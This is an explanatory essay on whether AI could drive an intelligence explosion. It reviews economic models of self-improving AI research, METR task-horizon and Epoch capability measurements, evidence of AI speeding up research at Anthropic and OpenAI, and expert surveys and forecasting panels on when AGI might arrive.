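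Some software also brings no benefit without more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the software and T is the computing power used in training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. Real software does not have such a strict limit, but there is evidence that the largest gains from new methods have come at large scale.

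A lack of data limits progress more in some fields than in others. A programming agent can check in seconds whether its code runs faster, so it can generate its own training material. An agent working in biology may have to wait for cells to grow before it can check a result.

Each generation also takes time to build. Training a leading model can last three months or more, while the ninth doubling in the table takes about two weeks. A delay like this in every generation rules out the infinity, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves, but not an explosion in the ordinary sense, since one generation could bring several doublings. Shorter generations don't necessarily produce a singularity either. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, a thousand generations take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4, and the total has no upper limit.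 For a singularity, the time per generation has to shrink faster than that. Companies can improve a trained model without starting again, but nobody knows how far this can go.

The equation leaves out all of these limits. If they held back progress from the start, there would be no explosion. But they might do so only after AI systems had become thousands of times more capable, and then the equation would be a good guide over the period that mattered.

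### From software to the whole economy

Many parts of the economy depend much less on software than AI research does. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out the conditions under which automation could make growth accelerate or even explode. They are cautious mainly because the tasks machines cannot do may hold back everything else.

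Suppose production takes a hundred hours of work, all of it necessary, and machines learn to do 95 of the hours a thousand times faster. The job then takes 5.095 hours, so output rises by a factor of just under 20. Making the machines a million times faster would raise the factor only to about 20. To keep growing, the economy has to automate more of the remaining five hours. If it automates half of what is left every year, the limit on output doubles every year. That growth would be extraordinary but still exponential. A singularity would require the remaining share of human work to shrink even faster or vanish.

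The bottleneck objection is strongest if technical limits or laws permanently prevent machines from doing a few essential tasks, and much weaker if automating those tasks only takes time. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek showed in 2026 that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. Economists lack data on which tasks would remain unautomated and how much they would matter.

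Demand can also limit growth. When a product gets cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements to it add less to growth. A good that makes up 10 percent of spending and grows by 50 percent a year adds 5 percentage points to growth. If people buy all they want and its share falls to 1 percent, the same improvement adds only half a point. For AI to raise growth permanently by making products cheaper, buyers would have to keep shifting their spending towards whatever it makes cheap.

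The American economist William Nordhaus used economic data to test whether a singularity was approaching, by which he meant a large acceleration in growth, not infinite growth. According to Kendiukhov, Nordhaus's 2015 tests suggested that it was not near. Thorstad treats economic claims of this kind as weaker than Good's and worth serious consideration. Because the tests use economy-wide data, they could miss a software explosion that began inside one company long before it changed national statistics. Recent data also show little sign of acceleration. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

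In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined whether AI could make economic growth about ten times as fast as today's. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence in it was not justified.

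In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technical development into years or months. A century of progress in a decade would require science to move ten times as fast. AI software reaches the same factor after 17 months in the worked case, but a tenfold increase is much harder to achieve across science as a whole, because faster progress in software does not by itself speed up drug trials, telescopes or factories.

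Economic growth could in turn speed up AI. Better systems bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on chips and data to build still better ones. This loop can accelerate progress even if the returns to software research are low. It is slower than a loop of software improvements alone because it requires building factories and power stations, and it cannot outgrow the economy for long. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by 243.

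### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues asked how close the present situation is to the line. They define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training chips. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better software.

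For the first, they divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI systems. Tripling software efficiency raises a system's score by about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points alone must triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

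The actual figure seems to be lower. The AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clearly positive effect on engineers' speed. Its 2026 model, Claude Opus 4.8, scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At that rate, tripling software efficiency multiplies research effort by 1.9 instead of the necessary 3.

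This calculation is rough, and other reasonable inputs can change the result. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate cited in the same paper suggests, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. But the fourfold gain behind that estimate is very probably too high, because it comes from the staff's own impressions and covers only the human part of the work. A twofold gain would lower the estimate to about 4 percent, short of either threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. In a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two employees who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose". They don't think the evidence for any of the bottlenecks is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and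 rapid acceleration.

The paper also explains how an acceleration could start and then stop. AI may be very good at improving one part of the software and useless at improving another. If each part accounts for half the cost, perfecting the first only doubles overall efficiency. Such growth spurts could look like the start of an explosion. Even a longer acceleration could be narrow, with AI systems rapidly getting better at mathematics and optimising code but becoming hardly more useful in most jobs.

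Chan and colleagues start from the same evidence but sound more urgent. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They accept that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. They define an intelligence explosion as years of advances happening in months or less, which does not require anything to become infinite.

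The two papers conflict less than their tone suggests, because they describe different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a 1 percent improvement in software currently adds a little under 0.6 percent to research effort. In the model of full automation, it adds 1 percent. As AI takes over more of the research, the first figure should move towards the second, and the outcome will then depend on r.

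Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on work for which people had up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. With a tenfold margin of error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's, and it does not account for whether 20 million researchers could find enough separate problems to work on.

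They argue that an explosion is consistent with the evidence and dangerous enough to prepare for, but they don't claim that it is likely. They want governments to require companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems. Almost nobody outside the companies has these figures now, and they would help narrow down r and show whether the limits on computing power are real.

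Even with r well above 1, the acceleration would have to stop, because r must fall below 1 as software approaches computational and physical limits. The authors do not know how much progress is possible before then. They also allow that generally superhuman AI might not speed up the rest of technology very much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval take time.

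## What measurements of present AI systems show

Measurements can help determine whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, which theory alone doesn't settle. But they help only if we distinguish how capable AI systems are (the level), how fast they are improving (the growth rate), and whether they are improving faster than before (the change in the growth rate).

Suppose two companies record once a year the longest task their AI systems can complete, measured in hours of human work. The first company records 1, 8, 64 and 512 hours, and the second records 1, 4, 32 and 512. The first company's figure doubles three times every year, so its growth rate is constant, even though the yearly gain rises from 7 hours to 448. The second company's figure doubles twice in the first year, three times in the second and four times in the third. Only the second company's growth rate is rising,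 as an intelligence explosion requires. If both patterns continue for two more years, the first company will reach 32,768 hours and the second 1,048,576.

### Task horizons

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems get. The length of the task is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI system then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

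p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50 percent horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The 80 percent horizon is h × 4^(−1/b), which is a quarter of h if b is 1.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

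The growth rate depends on where the data begin. METR (2026) published these doubling times in January 2026:

| Data from | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Horizons have grown faster since about 2024 than before, but it is less clear that they are still accelerating. METR updated the series in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is longer than the earlier estimate of 89 days, but METR had changed its tasks, so the difference isn't good evidence of a slowdown either. METR had also compared curves for models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

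The longest tasks in METR's original collection took people about 16 hours. If a system completes most of them, there are few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to half. The estimate then depends on a handful of tasks and on how success is assumed to fall as tasks get longer. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

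Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore tested newer systems on a wider range of work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal, the best of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of METR's original tasks have results that a computer can check, but the new tests also included work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of these evaluations useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

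### One score from many tests

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model a single score. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to be scored. Because many models have results on several of the same benchmarks, Epoch can estimate both how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The scale is arbitrary, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and older scores can shift by a few points when it adds new results.

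Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 in mathematics alone and 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Among the models METR tested, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year equals 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, close to METR's own figures. Both series indicate that progress sped up once, around 2024, and has been fast but steady since.

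Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale can show whether progress is steady. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody knows whether the step from 160 to 161 on an index is as large as the step from 130 to 131, so a straight line could hide an acceleration or a slowdown. The objection applies less to a sudden change of slope, because smoothly stretching the scale can bend a straight line into a curve but can't create or remove a kink at a particular date. The change in 2024 was therefore probably real, unless the tests happened to favour what reasoning models do best.

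### What the companies count

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first inside the companies that build it. Their most quoted figures measure activity, such as the share of code AI writes, rather than research progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company's research has sped up by much less than its coding.

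OpenAI publishes a more useful measure, the share of real research tasks that its AI agents complete on their own, grouped by how long a person would need. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the results itself, and no outsider has published a check of them.

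In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a sceptical conclusion from the same data. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long, after allowing for faulty tools and for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Similar data from Google give about nine minutes. Estimates that combine Epoch's index with METR's horizons are 33 times as long as his OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as his Google figure. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

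OpenAI's numbers can support both accounts. METR's formula, applied to the success rates with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from four numbers, and the 80 percent horizons are far shorter than any of the tasks used. But it shows how agents could become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable at short ones. An 80 percent standard is also very demanding when some tasks are faulty, because even a perfect agent can't score above 80 percent if a fifth of the tasks are impossible.

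Part of the gap in level arises because the people METR times don't know the project. Someone who works in the field every day may be up to ten times faster, so a task METR counts as ten hours may take that person one hour. A 33-fold gap is also only about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Naam's evidence on growth is therefore more important than his evidence on level, but it covers only a few months at one company.

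Epoch's staff have also tested the newest systems on their own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall capabilities must improve twice as fast as the best rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and it then invited METR to examine the claim.

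METR spent eleven weeks assessing the acceleration of AI R&D at Anthropic, with access to test results, training data and about 15 members of staff. It published its findings in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes several unreleased models. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

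METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence.

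This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders can't examine most of it. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. The tests also mostly cover tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved most.

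Explanations for the acceleration also differ. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Anthropic's pace of progress could have doubled while Epoch's index kept rising at a steady rate. Epoch's trend follows the best public model from any company, so a company that is behind can improve twice as fast without making the trend steeper. The index also leaves out Anthropic's unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no faster growth afterwards, but that the internal models rule this out. If he is right, the public index should rise faster as companies release models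 of that quality. If it keeps rising by 14 points a year through 2027, the case for a general acceleration will be much weaker.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in a November filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

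Future progress depends heavily on whether the pace doubles once or keeps doubling. If it doubles once and stays there, the next ten years will bring twenty years of progress at the old rate. If it doubles again every year, they will bring 2,046 years of progress. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this. METR's data contain one change of pace, and whether another follows depends on the returns to research effort, which the index does not measure.

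### From a working week to a lifetime

The following table extends METR's trend from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, comparing a doubling every four months with the older rate of every seven months. It assumes 2,000 working hours a year and a 40-year working life.

| Task length | Hours | Doublings needed | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 170 | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
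| Working year | 2,000 | 5.6 | October 2028 | March 2030 |
| Working lifetime | 80,000 | 11.0 | July 2030 | April 2033 |

The last row is arithmetic, not a forecast of anything METR could measure. Timing a year-long task would mean paying someone for a year, and at four months per doubling the horizon would grow eightfold before that person finished. Timing a lifetime's task would take too long for the result to matter. METR could ask experts to estimate the length instead, but the measurement would then depend on their guesses about work that nobody has done alone.

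Long tasks are also hard to define. METR counts only coherent pieces of work that people can't easily divide, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Teams divide up most projects that take 80,000 hours. Some work may need one mind for decades, but there is no large collection of such tasks with clear success criteria. The measure probably stops being useful somewhere between a working month and a working year. The faster trend reaches that range by 2028 and, if it continued, would pass the age of the universe in 2040.

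### How far ahead the series can inform

Small differences in the assumed growth rate soon produce large differences in the predicted time horizon. In its original paper, from March 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a doubling time of seven months, perhaps shorter in 2024. For GPT-6 Astra, released nineteen months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a seven-month doubling time would have predicted a horizon of about five and a half hours, and a four-month doubling time about 22 hours. The reported horizon is about a working week, so even the faster trend gave a prediction that was too low by almost half, although part of the difference may come from METR's change of tasks.

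After three years, the four-month and seven-month trends differ by a factor of about 15, and after ten years by a factor of 7,400. Changes in the growth rate are even harder to predict. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These series can therefore inform forecasts for one or two years, or perhaps three with wide margins. Beyond that, a forecaster needs a theory of what drives progress and what would stop it.

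None of the series contains information about later centuries. They compare machines with people on tasks that people can do, so they end once machines can do all of these tasks. They also don't measure how much energy a civilisation can use, or who will control it. METR's 80 percent series rose from a few seconds in 2020 to four hours in early 2026, which is about twelve doublings. At three doublings a year, there would be more than 2,900 further doublings by the year 3000.

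## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Measurements of AI systems can't supply dates more than a few years ahead, so researchers often ask people who know the field. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey that the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and the median answer gave an even chance by 2040 to 2050. Later surveys have reached more people and used stricter definitions, but their dates still differ by up to seventy years.

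### Every task, every occupation

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest series of surveys since 2016. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth edition, published in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, then removed the people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580.

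Some respondents estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others, chosen at random, estimate when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups are supposed to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes another random split, in which half the respondents give the years by which they expect a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a milestone being reached, and the other half give the chance for set numbers of years ahead. The answers of people asked for probabilities tend to imply later dates. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

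| Answers from | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

There should be hardly any gap. A surgeon's occupation consists of tasks such as reading scans, cutting and talking to patients. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all the tasks in a surgeon's job or any other. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 edition, notes the conflict but doesn't resolve it. Mowshowitz asked whether the researchers really expected machines to do everything better than people for two generations while some jobs remained impossible to automate. He suspected they hadn't thought very hard about it.

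The order of the questions may be part of the explanation. Before the question about all occupations, respondents consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and name one they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey answers and advised against quoting a single year. When he pooled the two questions, the median expert put the chance of full automation at 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103. Individual researchers disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers for 2048 ran from 1 to 60 percent.

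The dates also depend on who answers. In the 2016 survey, published as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers from Asia expected machines to match people at every task in 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers were about equally likely to reply, but it invites only people who publish at certain conferences. Portfolio notes that the leading AI companies publish less and less at these conferences, so their staff are probably underrepresented.

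That could make the dates too late. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. But people who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to enter the field, which would make the dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this as a bias of expert surveys.

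### Dates from other panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Of these experts and superforecasters, 264 had also completed the first survey nine months earlier.

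The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of the economically useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists gave a median probability of 80 percent that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a median year of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

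The experts' median date would be later if it weren't conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. If AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability is 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional probability was 50 percent for 2050 and 75 percent for 2065, so the unconditional median would be around 2057. This is approximate, because the medians of separate answers don't have to fit together exactly.

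Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. As of July 2026, about 1,900 people had answered its question about when the first general AI system will arrive, and their median forecast was October 2032. The system must pass as a person for two hours with judges who are trying to detect it, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and use a robot to assemble a model car. Another question, about "weakly general" AI, had a median of August 2028. It requires no robot and has easier tasks, including school mathematics and an old video game.

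The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes the most detailed short-term forecasts. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a company that has a superhuman AI programmer by March 2027 and superintelligence by about the end of that year. Kokotajlo's own median at the time was 2028, somewhat later than in the scenario.

When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the others were on schedule. At that pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive 35 months after publication instead of 23, in March 2028. In April 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that an AI system able to replace an AI company's entire programming staff would exist by mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland gave the same odds for mid-2030.

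In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a small online survey of 103 researchers, covered in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of those surveyed, 22 percent thought AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent expected it in three to five, so the median falls between 2029 and 2031. Yet 52 percent also said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

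| Forecast | Asked | Milestone | Condition | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | Conversation, school mathematics, a video game | None | August 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Replaces all programmers at an AI company | None | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | Wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person | None | 2029–2031 |
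| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | Two-hour conversation test, knowledge, programming, a robot | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Panel agrees AGI exists before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Every mainly non-physical occupation | Panel agrees AGI exists before 2100 | 2050 |
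| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |

The earliest and latest dates are about 70 years apart. The answers to the two AI Impacts questions differ by 56 years, although random groups of the same researchers answered them in the same month. Wording alone can therefore produce a difference four-fifths as large as the whole spread. The forecasts of experts and superforecasters, who answered the same question, differ by three years.

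Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would have all the abilities in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which leaves out physical work. Yet the institute's experts give this easier milestone a date of 2050, while the researchers AI Impacts surveyed give the harder one 2042. The institute's experts may be allowing time for a product to reach the market and for the panel to accept it as AGI, or they may be more cautious than the AI Impacts group.

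A question about other people's opinions can also be mistaken for a question about the future. For the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert expected 23 percent to choose "rapid", and the institute presented this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because an expert who is certain that 23 percent will choose "rapid" sees no chance that most panelists will.

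### Researchers on the intelligence explosion

AI Impacts asks each respondent one of three questions about an intelligence explosion. One is how likely it is that the argument for such an explosion is broadly correct. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* quotes a version of the argument, in which feedback could make technical progress more than ten times as fast within five years once AI systems do nearly all research and development. In 2016, 29 percent of respondents thought the argument was likely to be broadly correct, 21 percent gave it about even odds and 50 percent thought it unlikely. By 2022, the median answer was about even odds.

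In another question, respondents suppose that machines can already do every task and estimate the chance that global technical progress will then increase dramatically, for example tenfold. The median in 2016 was 20 percent within two years and 80 percent within thirty. The thirty-year median was still 80 percent in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Respondents to the remaining question gave a 60 percent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of matching them.

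So most researchers who doubted the argument probably doubted its speed. They expected a large acceleration over decades, which is about as fast as Chalmers assumed and much slower than in recent models of software research, where it takes months. Their answers are hard to check because two people who both say "tenfold" may be imagining quite different futures.

Researchers took the possibility more seriously in the 2025 interviews. Twenty of the 25 told Field and colleagues that automating AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They didn't necessarily expect an explosion, since a risk can be urgent without being likely.

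### How far the medians move

Someone who expects to give an earlier date next year should give it now. If respondents make good use of the evidence they have, the date should be about as likely to move later as earlier from one edition of a survey to the next. But in the AI Impacts series, the date for all tasks moved earlier all three times, by 19 years in total. This doesn't prove a bias, especially as the largest move followed the release of ChatGPT, which surprised most people.

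Other evidence also suggests that experts have been slow to adjust. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, soon after the survey closed, an AI system reached the score on a hard programming test that experts had predicted for the end of 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less.

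The forecast date for all occupations moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, although AI improved a great deal in those years, and then 48 years earlier by October 2023. Between the last two surveys, AI Impacts widened its invitations from two conferences to six venues, which may explain some of the second change. Researchers learned a lot from ChatGPT, but they can't have had strong reasons for a date that moved so far in little over a year.

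Other forecasts have moved later too. In December 2024, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2031. By July 2026, it was October 2032. The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back by several years after publishing *AI 2027*, then moved them earlier in April 2026. Before that change, Kokotajlo's date was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

A survey with 1,500 respondents can look very precise, because adding or removing a few people would hardly change the median. The changes between editions are a better guide to how uncertain the date is. Between the 2022 edition and the next one a year later, the forecast moved by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. These figures measure how much researchers' answers changed, not how far those answers are from the date when machines will do the work. The responses in the newest edition were already 21 months old when it was published.

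### Questions about later centuries

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question ends at 2100, but AI Impacts sets no final year, so some of its answers fall in later centuries. In 2016, its median respondent expected the chance of full automation of labour to reach 90 percent only after 200 years, in 2216. For a study published in 2021 by Resources for the Future, an American research institute, ten experts on economic growth gave ranges for income per person as far ahead as 2300.

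None of these panels has a question about the year 3000 or 10,000. Around 1990, Sandia National Laboratories asked teams of experts to estimate how likely people were to dig into a nuclear waste store by accident over the next 10,000 years, a much narrower question than what technology will exist.

Such questions are easy to write, but it is hard to give anyone a reason to answer them carefully. A forecasting tournament usually scores a probability p by the penalty

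(p − x)²,

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80 percent loses 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the forecaster really believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p equals q, so honesty is the best policy. But nobody can work out the penalty until x is known, and for an event in the year 3000 that takes 974 years.

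Betting markets don't make forecasts about the distant future reliable. Suppose a contract pays $1 in the year 3000 if people are living outside the Solar System by then, and it now costs 50 cents. Even a trader who is certain it will pay can only double the money over 974 years, a return of 0.07 percent a year. A savings account pays more, so the trader has no reason to buy the contract and correct its price. Questions about the year 3000 also give forecasters no chance to find out when they were wrong and improve.

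### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Two panels answer the same question separately, and each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other panel's median. The organisers can pay everyone as soon as both panels have finished, even if the event is thousands of years away. The idea is that forecasters who expect the other panel to be competent and to try hard will give their best guess at the truth, because it is also their best guess at the other panel's answer.

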